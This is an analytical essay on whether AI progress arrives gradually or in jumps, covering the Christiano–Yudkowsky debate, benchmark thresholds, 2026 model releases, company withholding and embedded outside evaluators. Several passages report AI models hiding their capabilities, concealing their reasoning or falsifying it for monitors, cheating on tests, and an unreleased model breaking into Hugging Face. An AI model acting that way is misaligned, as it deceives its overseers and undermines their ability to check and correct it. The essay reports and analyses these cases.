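Christiano pictures many competitors improving methods that they all know about. If a trivial change could make a product ten times better, some company would already have made it, so the industry uses up its large, easy gains early and then advances by many smaller ones. Yudkowsky thinks that some inventions do almost nothing until the last piece is in place. The Wright brothers, for example, built the first aeroplane that flew at all rather than lengthening the wings of one that nearly flew. On this view,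 the first transformative AI will appear when somebody finds the missing piece, and steady gains from enlarging existing systems will not show how soon that will happen.

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for jumps is human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with little effect, then roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans, who went on to build spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so an easy improvement in those abilities could go unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department. Sales leap when it finally opens one, but only because the company had neglected something obvious. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they should miss fewer such gains.

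Yudkowsky accepts that AI developers, unlike evolution, are aiming for general ability. But the human case still shows that a fairly small change to a brain can produce a huge range of new skills at once, and he sees no reason to rule out an equivalent in AI.

The two sides disagree about whether a cheap and enormously valuable improvement could still be undiscovered. Christiano's mechanism is most convincing where many people are already working on the thing that matters. It applies better now than it did in 2008, because thousands of researchers and billions of dollars a year go into AI. It gives less reason to rule out a jump from an idea that all the large competitors consider unpromising. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

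One good recent test case is the release of "reasoning" models, which began in late 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem before replying, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The research group Epoch AI checked several measures of AI ability for a break in the trend and found that three had accelerated, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Another measure, which relied on a setup that developers had not been training for, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data. So the new method sped up progress in the areas it suited. Perhaps Christiano would not have expected one idea to have such a large effect, but the gains still came over a succession of models.

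### How a steady gain can look sudden

AI's effects may jump even if its underlying abilities improve smoothly. If a task has 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins the whole, an AI agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about 0.6% of its attempts. At 99% it will succeed in about 37%, and at 99.9% in about 90%. Someone who needed the finished task would see a useless system become dependable, though its accuracy on each step had risen by less than five percentage points.

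The same thing happens over time. Suppose that an agent's error rate on each step starts at 8% and halves every six months:

| Month | Errors per step | 100-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 4% | 1.7% |
| 12 | 2% | 13% |
| 18 | 1% | 37% |
| 24 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 30 | 0.25% | 78% |

The agent improves at a constant pace, but nearly all of the visible progress comes after the first six months. A firm that tried it at month 0 and again at month 6 might well give up on it, even though the agent would be able to do a third of the work a year later.

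An analyst who plotted the length of task that the agent completes half the time would not be surprised. With an error rate of e per step, that length is about 0.69 ÷ e steps, or 14 steps at 5%, 69 at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. The length doubles each time the error rate halves, so the analyst's chart would show regular doublings while the firm's showed a long flat stretch and then a steep climb.

Real agents behave somewhat like this. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. But the arithmetic is too simple because it assumes that every step carries the same independent risk. Agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, and some tasks need a skill they lack. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded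 on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Better reliability alone would help mainly with the mixed group.

Thresholds also explain some of the jumps in older technologies. AI Impacts found that records for flying speed rose from 1903 to 1976 with only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Yet the fastest speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic jumped to 106 knots in 1919, a gain of 351 years by the same measure. Aeroplanes had been faster than ships for some time, but none could fly far enough to make the crossing until that year.

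A smooth trend gives warning only if people know which curve to watch and where on it the threshold lies. Yudkowsky doubts that they will, since the right measure may become obvious only in hindsight. Shah and colleagues admit to a similar worry about their own evidence. Critics of emergence have shown that many sudden gains disappear when researchers score the same answers with partial credit. But users care whether a program runs, and researchers may think of the smoother scale only after the jump.

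### Three advances in 2026

Several events in 2026 looked sudden to the public, and they make useful tests because the answer differs from case to case.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how AI systems reason in unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while frontier models, the most capable at the time, scored below 1%. In November the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that on the standard setup GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The change of setup therefore accounts for about 30 points of GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score, and the fair comparison is the rise from below 1% to 79% in eight months.

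Nobody can express that climb in years of progress, because there was no earlier trend to compare it with. A score near zero does not show whether a model is far from success or just short of it. The most likely explanation is a threshold. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models made a similar climb in the strategy video game Slay the Spire, going in six months from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of their runs at the basic difficulty. A run involves a long series of decisions, and a few bad ones can end it, so a modest gain in reliability can turn most losses into wins.

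Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a better candidate for a real jump. In April 2026 the company restricted access to the model because of its skill at hacking. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. It found it unclear how much better the model was at discovering flaws in practice. So there was a jump in one part of hacking, exploiting flaws. A threshold probably made that jump feel bigger, because an attack that fails at its last stage gains the attacker nothing.

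A seven-month jump would have been too small to register in the survey of older technologies, but it can still matter. In the example of the 18-month law, a single jump of that size after the alarm would cut the warning from 24 months to 17, so the law would come into force a month late.

The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 were the most dramatic of the three. On 26 October, OpenAI published AI-written proofs of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and of the existence of pure quantum Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions, half of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, also appeared that month.

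The number of famous problems AI has solved is a poor measure of its underlying ability. A proof that is 95% complete leaves the problem open, so AI can improve for years without adding to the count. The count would show an extraordinary break after decades at or near zero, but there were earlier signs of progress. In May an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and by July a counterexample found with AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions.

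Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, gives some idea of how the models' underlying abilities were changing. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model and a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 166 overall and a record 170 in mathematics. Mathematics was somewhat ahead of the model's other skills, but the scores show nothing as large as the change that mathematicians experienced. The autumn proofs seem to have come when models crossed a threshold while their mathematical ability was rising quickly.

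Automatic checking probably let agents reach that threshold sooner. An agent that completes only 0.6% of its attempts at a 100-step task is useless to someone who has to inspect every attempt by hand. But if a computer can tell at once which attempts worked, and failures are independent, a hundred attempts give the user about a 45% chance of at least one success, and a thousand make one almost certain. Proof-checking software does this for mathematics, and a hacker learns quickly whether an attack has worked. Nobody can check a business plan or a new law that way, so progress in those areas may arrive later and look more gradual.

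### What the broad trends show

The most widely used overall measure is METR's time horizon, which is based on task length. METR pays skilled people to do each task, records how long they take, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. METR found that an exponential trend, doubling every seven months, fits the results from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Later models have improved faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months and reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially in an update of 20 November that used much longer tasks.

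The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of four months, a government that planned to act when AI reached eight-hour tasks could then act almost five months too early or too late without knowing it.

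Equal steps on a chart of AI time horizons may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from two to thirty minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A very small improvement in a model's ability could look like a jump on the chart if it carried the model through the easier range.

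Jumps are hardest to detect among the strongest models, where they would matter most, because the measure becomes unreliable at the top of its scale. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had described the abilities that matter for AI research as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

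Skills that a computer can't grade have lagged behind. In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to use, but the staff judged none of the tests useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with what OpenAI and Google report about AI's work inside their companies. At a success rate of 80%, the task lengths projected from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is widening. Smooth progress on tidy, checkable tasks therefore doesn't reliably predict progress on ordinary work, which could stay slow or catch up abruptly if developers found a way to train for it.

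Epoch AI's index draws on more kinds of test, and its top scores are close together. Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, Mantell and Stewart put Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and just behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Published scores for the same model can thus differ by as much as the gaps between rivals. No developer's public models were far ahead of the others', as one would expect from Christiano's picture of many competitors.

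The clearest change in 2026 was faster progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. OpenAI's base models have also been getting better at predicting text much faster than before. The acceleration surprised professional AI forecasters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%.

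A sudden jump is hard to tell apart from a steeper slope when there are so few models to plot. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's models in several ways and suspects there was a substantial jump with Mythos, followed by progress at about 1.6 times the earlier slope. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump being the whole explanation, but METR could publish very little of the underlying data, so outsiders cannot determine which explanation is right.

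The difference matters a good deal for warning time. A jump equal to seven months of progress leaves everyone seven months less to prepare, but only once, because progress then continues at its old pace. If progress instead becomes twice as fast and stays that way, the four doublings that would have taken 24 months take 12. This smooth change leaves officials five months less to prepare than the jump does, and it shortens every later warning too.

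## What people outside the laboratories can see

METR saw far more of Anthropic's progress than it could publish, and most outsiders see far less than METR does. Even gradual progress gives the world no warning until someone outside the laboratory learns of it. What outsiders learn depends on what companies disclose, which models they release, how well the available tests measure those models, and whether people use them for tasks hard enough to show what they can do.

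### From a trained model to public evidence

A developer usually learns about a new ability from its own tests, and even these can mislead it. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found in late 2024 that models strongly instructed to pursue a goal sometimes hid their true capabilities. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes internal models that conceal their reasoning or write a false account of it for the people monitoring them.

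The company then decides whether to release the model, publish its test scores, announce one achievement or keep quiet. In 2026 the public learned about some of the strongest models only from what they had done. As Mills recounts, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Unreleased models were also behind a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. A proof is excellent evidence that a model can do mathematics, but outsiders can't learn from it how good the model is at hacking, how often it failed or how long the company had been using it.

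Once a company releases a model, outsiders can run benchmarks on it, but every benchmark stops being informative when models get nearly everything right. Suppose a model's odds of answering a question correctly triple every six months. Its score goes from 50% to 75%, then to 90%, 96% and 99%. The first six months add 25 points and the last six add about two, although the odds improve by the same factor each time. Anyone watching only the score would think progress was slowing. A harder benchmark solves this problem but has no earlier results to compare with.

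Models can also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before METR could publish it.

### The progress that few people noticed

Even a published result may not reach the public. Lovely's January 2025 essay in TIME is about OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning models. In the preceding weeks, reporters had written that AI was hitting a wall. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested that making models larger no longer improved them in proportion, and other companies seemed to have the same trouble.

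Lovely found that many mainstream news sites did not mention OpenAI's o3 in the weeks after its announcement on 20 December 2024, and that headlines in the Wall Street Journal, WIRED and the New York Times around that time suggested AI was slowing down. But François Chollet, who co-created the ARC-AGI tests and whom some regarded as a sceptic, called o3 a "genuine breakthrough". On a test of doctoral-level science questions, the best model of June 2023 had barely beaten random guessing. OpenAI's o1 overtook human experts in September 2024, and o3 improved on o1's score by another 10%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether AI agents can fix real faults in software, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year.

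Lovely argues that most people had no occasion to notice the gains because they never do graduate-level science or repair large programs. They did notice that chatbots still made things up and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". A simpler explanation for part of the silence is that the public could not use o3 until the following spring. People also had some reason to think chatbots had hardly changed, since Lovely concedes that the year's gains together may have been a smaller leap than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

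The claim held up well for at least a year. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI called the gap between what AI could do and how most people used it "immense" and noted that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search.

AI became more visible to the public in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, fear of a catastrophe caused by AI captured public attention, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis that year. But people were noticing separate events, and they couldn't tell from a famous proof or a break-in how fast AI was improving or how advanced it had become. By the end of the year, more of the progress they were missing was in models that nobody outside the companies could use.

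### Iterative deployment and its conditions

OpenAI had a policy that was supposed to prevent this. In a 2023 statement of its plans for AGI, it argued for deploying each more powerful system and learning from it, because a gradual transition to a world with AGI would be better than a sudden one. People and institutions would have time to understand what was happening, try the systems, adapt the economy and write regulations. They could decide what they wanted from AI while mistakes would still do fairly little harm. OpenAI also distrusted planning in the abstract, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, and it hoped to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right".

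OpenAI attached conditions to the policy. It promised to become more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and to change its plans significantly if release came to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race. It did not specify what evidence would show that this had happened. It wanted independent audits before companies released new systems, and it wanted major governments to have insight into the largest training runs. It also did not expect progress to stay gradual, since an AGI that could speed up its own development might bring major changes surprisingly quickly.

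OpenAI restated the policy in early 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It said it had once seen the arrival of AGI as a single discontinuous moment, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. This view was not new, since the 2023 statement had already placed the first AGI on a continuum. But OpenAI now stated more strongly that deployment helps safety when AI progress is continuous. It kept some exceptions for dangerous models. It might restrict them to trusted users, or release tools and technologies that an AI had developed instead of the AI itself. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 reached the public in much the second way.

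The conclusion holds only if each release differs little from the last, which continuous research alone does not guarantee. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time, and that OpenAI's next systems might be very different from its last ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, objected that gradual rollouts can expose the world to harmful abilities before anyone has dealt with them fully.

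### GPT-2 and the argument over caution

The 2025 restatement also described OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company announced the model in February 2019 but held back the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news and other abuse. It let some journalists try a demonstration and published a much smaller version, followed by a larger one in May and another, half the size of the full model, in August. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that some researchers considered the delay a smart precaution, while others considered it a publicity stunt.

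Solaiman (2019), in *Release strategies and the social impacts of language models*, describes the gaps between GPT-2 releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Six months in, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a model of the full size, and two other teams had adopted staged release. By the time OpenAI released the full model in November, others had published larger ones, so withholding it offered little protection. OpenAI had nevertheless kept to its schedule to give developers of future powerful models a complete test case of staged release.

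In 2025 OpenAI cited its handling of GPT-2 as an example of how people act when they expect AGI to arrive suddenly. They can prepare only by practising for its arrival, so they treat weak systems with "outsized caution". Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a blunter version of the passage, in which the caution is "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power.

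Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected this account. In the posts that Nolan quotes, he said the company had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, which was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said none of the caution depended on believing in discontinuous AGI. He was more worried about the future, because under the new account OpenAI seemed to treat concerns as alarmist and to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would do anything except keep releasing products.

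OpenAI's own documents from 2019 support Brundage on what the company did. They describe a series of steps with analysis in between, which they present as practice for more powerful models. They don't show what every member of staff privately expected of AGI. The caution wasn't necessarily a mistake just because GPT-2 did little harm, since nobody knew beforehand that it would do little harm, and the company delayed access to a model with few practical uses by only nine months. Brundage's worry about the burden of proof also matters to the case for gradual progress, because if a company will slow down only when danger is obvious, the early and ambiguous evidence from gradual progress won't change what it does.

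### A policy that suits the company

The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* observes that learning from real products fits OpenAI's commercial strategy well. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, told Nolan that the 2025 post felt like marketing. A company that sells access to its models has to release them anyway, so frequent releases are weak evidence that it cares about public learning.

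None of this makes OpenAI's reasons bad. Hundreds of millions of people know roughly what a language model can do because OpenAI gave them one to try, and no technical report could have taught them that. The company's motives are easier to judge when informing the public would put it at a disadvantage. If OpenAI wants society to have time to adapt, it also has reason to tell people about strong models it isn't ready to sell, and to let in investigators whose findings it can't control. In 2026 it did some of both, with large exceptions.

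### How withholding turns a slope into steps

Suppose a company's best model improves smoothly, doubling in ability every six months, but the company releases a new model only once a year.

| Month | Best model inside the company | Best public model, with a new one released every 12 months | The same, if each model is nine months old on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.35 |
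| 12 | 4 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 8 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 16 | 16 | 5.7 |

If a company releases one model a year, the public sees no progress for twelve months and then a fourfold increase in capability. If each model is also nine months old when it comes out, then just before each release the company's best model is about eleven times as capable as the best one available to the public.

The delay shortens the warning time by the same amount. In the earlier example of the 18-month law, officials who learn nine months late that AI has reached the alarm level have 15 months left instead of 24, so the law comes into force three months late.

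Outsiders can correct for a delay if they know how long it is. An analyst who knew that public models were nine months old, and that ability doubled every six months, could multiply the public models' ability by 2.8 to get that of the company's best model. The correction fails when the company changes its schedule without telling anyone or when progress speeds up. If ability doubled every three months, a nine-month delay would mean an eightfold difference, and an analyst who still multiplied by 2.8 would think the company's best model was about a third as capable as it was.

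In November 2026, nobody outside the companies could confidently estimate how capable their unreleased models were. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, but the sources were anonymous and didn't say how large the gap was. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

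If companies did stop releasing their best models, the public would see progress stop while the unreleased models kept improving. AI would appear to have stalled, as it did in late 2024, and people would have better reason to believe it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can learn about a model that the company has not released to the public. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release come too late, because a model can do damage while only its developer is using it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone. The Hugging Face incident happened much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model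 could not have caught it.

In February and March 2026, METR tried a different arrangement, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that the companies could not veto the report but could redact or anonymise their own information, and that any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR needs the companies' cooperation for the next report. Readers therefore have more reason to trust the broad findings than to assume that a company had no problems because the report mentions none.

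Outside evaluators gained much deeper access in the autumn. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised them "employee-like access", and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It aims instead for evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Six METR employees now work in its offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

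METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

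That is enough for an official who trusts METR and wants to know whether to worry. It is much less useful to a forecaster, who needs data to fit a trend, or to anyone who has to persuade a sceptical legislature. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR doesn't deserve that much trust, because its staff are too few and have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives them. METR has since published its November assessment, which alarmed many people and so can't have been what Anthropic's publicists would have chosen. But Anthropic can still revoke METR's authority, because the arrangement is voluntary.

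OpenAI sets tighter terms for outside evaluators. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert human control. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

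Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study, starting in early December, of several OpenAI models, including at least one that the company uses only internally. The restriction that matters most here is that Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The public will therefore read only about models it can already use, though OpenAI's board-level safety committee will get the complete findings. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused, so readers will know where some of the gaps are.

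Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. An evaluator might learn from those messages about a problem that nobody had thought to mention. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI started the programme voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised.

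Evaluators' reports may also arrive late. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked for companies to get time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is normal for software flaws, where early publication would help attackers. It makes less sense for findings about a model's capabilities, because the company has nothing to fix and each month of delay gives the public a month less warning.

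### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published figures that many companies treat as a trade secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by its chief scientist, records how well OpenAI's models predict text before any further training turns them into assistants. The measure is log-perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would learn from the figures where OpenAI stood, but thought it more urgent for the industry to agree on shared safety measures.

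*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a trend to the record, which covers 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. The paper's best estimate for the date of the change is February 2026. OpenAI published the figures on 22 November, so outsiders learned of the change about nine months late, the same delay as in the example above. OpenAI's staff would have needed several models to be sure that the trend had changed, so their head start was probably shorter than nine months.

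The record also helps settle the argument of late 2024 about whether AI had hit a wall. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes it as evidence, at last, from a closed laboratory that pretraining had kept improving. The improvement was slow, and outsiders had no way to tell it from no improvement until the data came out two years later.

People outside the laboratories can use these figures to make their own projections. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take about three years at the old pace and five or six months at the new one. A government that knew only the old pace could have expected those abilities more than two years later than the new pace implies. The projection is still rough. OpenAI measured the models on its own private code, so nobody else can repeat the test,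 and log-perplexity doesn't measure what models gain from reasoning before they answer. Nobody can infer from it which abilities will appear at 0.70, either.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanks OpenAI for publishing the record even though doing so put it at a real disadvantage. The publication is the best evidence that OpenAI's interest in public understanding goes beyond sales, although a company that wants its rivals to agree to limits also benefits from proposing its own measure.

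### Withholding the model and withholding the facts

Companies have good reasons to keep a dangerous model from the public. A model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview would help criminals as much as anyone. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can never take them back. And if insiders are right that they can't reliably control their newest systems, releasing one so that society can learn from its mistakes would be reckless. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would change course if the risks of deployment grew too large.

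But withholding a model protects the public less than it seems to. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the models that harmed an outside company by breaking into Hugging Face were unreleased. Withholding also prevents the learning that iterative deployment was meant to provide. Users can't find faults that the developer missed, and schools, hospitals and employers can't prepare for a system they have never tried.

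Companies could reduce that drawback by withholding the model but publishing the facts about it: that it exists, when they finished training it, how it scores on standard tests and what has gone wrong. None of this would help a criminal much. An explanation of how a company doubled the speed of its research is riskier to publish, because it could help rivals do the same, which would shorten everyone's warning time. Anthropic gave roughly that reason for its redactions. It is a fair reason to hide a method but a weaker one to hide a result, since competitors can learn from a score or a rate of progress how far the leader has got, but not how it got there.

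Companies can also brief governments in confidence. Officials could then start to prepare, but they could not show the evidence to the voters and legislators whose support they would need for anything expensive or unpopular.

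## How people notice gradual change and when they act on it together

Evidence about AI is useful as a warning only if people react to it. A familiar objection to the case for gradual progress is that people overlook slow change. Biologists today reject the story usually told to support this objection, in which a frog jumps out of boiling water but stays in slowly heated water until it dies. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that a frog stayed in slowly heated water only if he had removed its brain, while an intact one tried to escape at about 25 °C. A few later experimenters reported that frogs did stay when the water was heated extremely slowly. Experiments on people are better evidence, and some show that people miss large changes that happen slowly.

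### Changes that people miss while looking for them

In *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024), volunteers watched 20-second cartoon videos. A large object in the middle, such as a car, faded from one colour to another over 16 seconds. One to three other details each changed within a second; in one video, a rocket tilted the other way. The volunteers knew that something might change, and afterwards they described any changes they had noticed.

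In two versions of an experiment, people watched five videos each and noticed 0.7% and 0.4% of the slow colour changes, compared with 58% and 53% of the quick ones. People usually notice more slow changes than this, because the researchers used videos in which nobody had spotted the colour change before. In an earlier experiment with a wider range of videos, 12% of the 923 participants noticed the slow change, and participants noticed 44% of the quick ones. People noticed a slow change more often when the two colours were less alike. About a quarter of viewers noticed blue fading to yellow, but hardly anyone noticed yellow fading to orange.

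The colours were easy to tell apart. In three videos where everyone had missed the slow change from yellow to orange, nearly 80% of viewers noticed when the change was quick. In videos without any quick changes, viewers still noticed only 4 of 174 slow fades, so the quick changes were not distracting people from the slow ones.

Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, conclude that people miss slow changes because the visual system blends what it sees now with what it saw a moment ago. They showed people a couch that slowly changed colour, stopped at a random moment and asked them to pick its current colour from a wheel. People's answers followed the change but lagged behind it, rather than staying at the original colour, and the gap grew the longer the change went on. In one experiment with 198 people, the answers moved only about a third as far as the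 real colour, and 78% said they had noticed no change. The answers also lagged in a laboratory experiment with 12 people who knew that the colour could change.

These experiments tested a few seconds of vision, and people don't perceive AI's abilities the way they perceive the colour of a couch. They can check how far AI has come by giving the same task to a model from 2024 and one from 2026. New models also arrive with names and launch events, which makes them more like the quick changes in the videos. But people can still miss gradual progress if they compare each model only with the one before. If every monthly release makes 8% fewer errors than the last, few users will notice any single improvement, yet after two years the model will make 86% fewer errors.

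### Why a lake that stops freezing is easier to notice

A gradual change is easier to notice when it pushes something past a threshold. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account by researchers who study climate perception, traces their idea to Princeton, New Jersey. The town's lake had not frozen over for several years in a row, and residents missed skating on it, though the town had suffered no dramatic floods or fires.

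*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) tested the idea in a series of experiments with 799 people. Some participants saw a fictional town's winter temperatures over the years, and others saw only whether its lake had frozen each winter. The two sets of data had equally strong trends. Those who saw the lake data thought that climate change had affected the town more, and even that the temperature had changed more. The effect on perceived impact was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

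Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggested a reason. Those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to think the pattern had shifted at some point, and they agreed more closely on when. The researchers call this an illusion of sudden change, because the underlying trend was gradual.

News about AI often takes the same yes-or-no form, since a mathematical problem is either open or solved. This makes progress easier to notice, but it can also delay the warning. In the earlier example, an AI agent's error rate halves every six months. Checking every six months whether the agent completes a 100-step task more often than not would give four noes followed by two yeses. People would easily notice the change at month 24, but they couldn't have predicted it from the four noes. The lake gives earlier warning because it occasionally stays unfrozen in mild winters, long before it stops freezing altogether.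 A series of increasingly hard tasks would likewise give earlier warning of AI progress than one famous problem.

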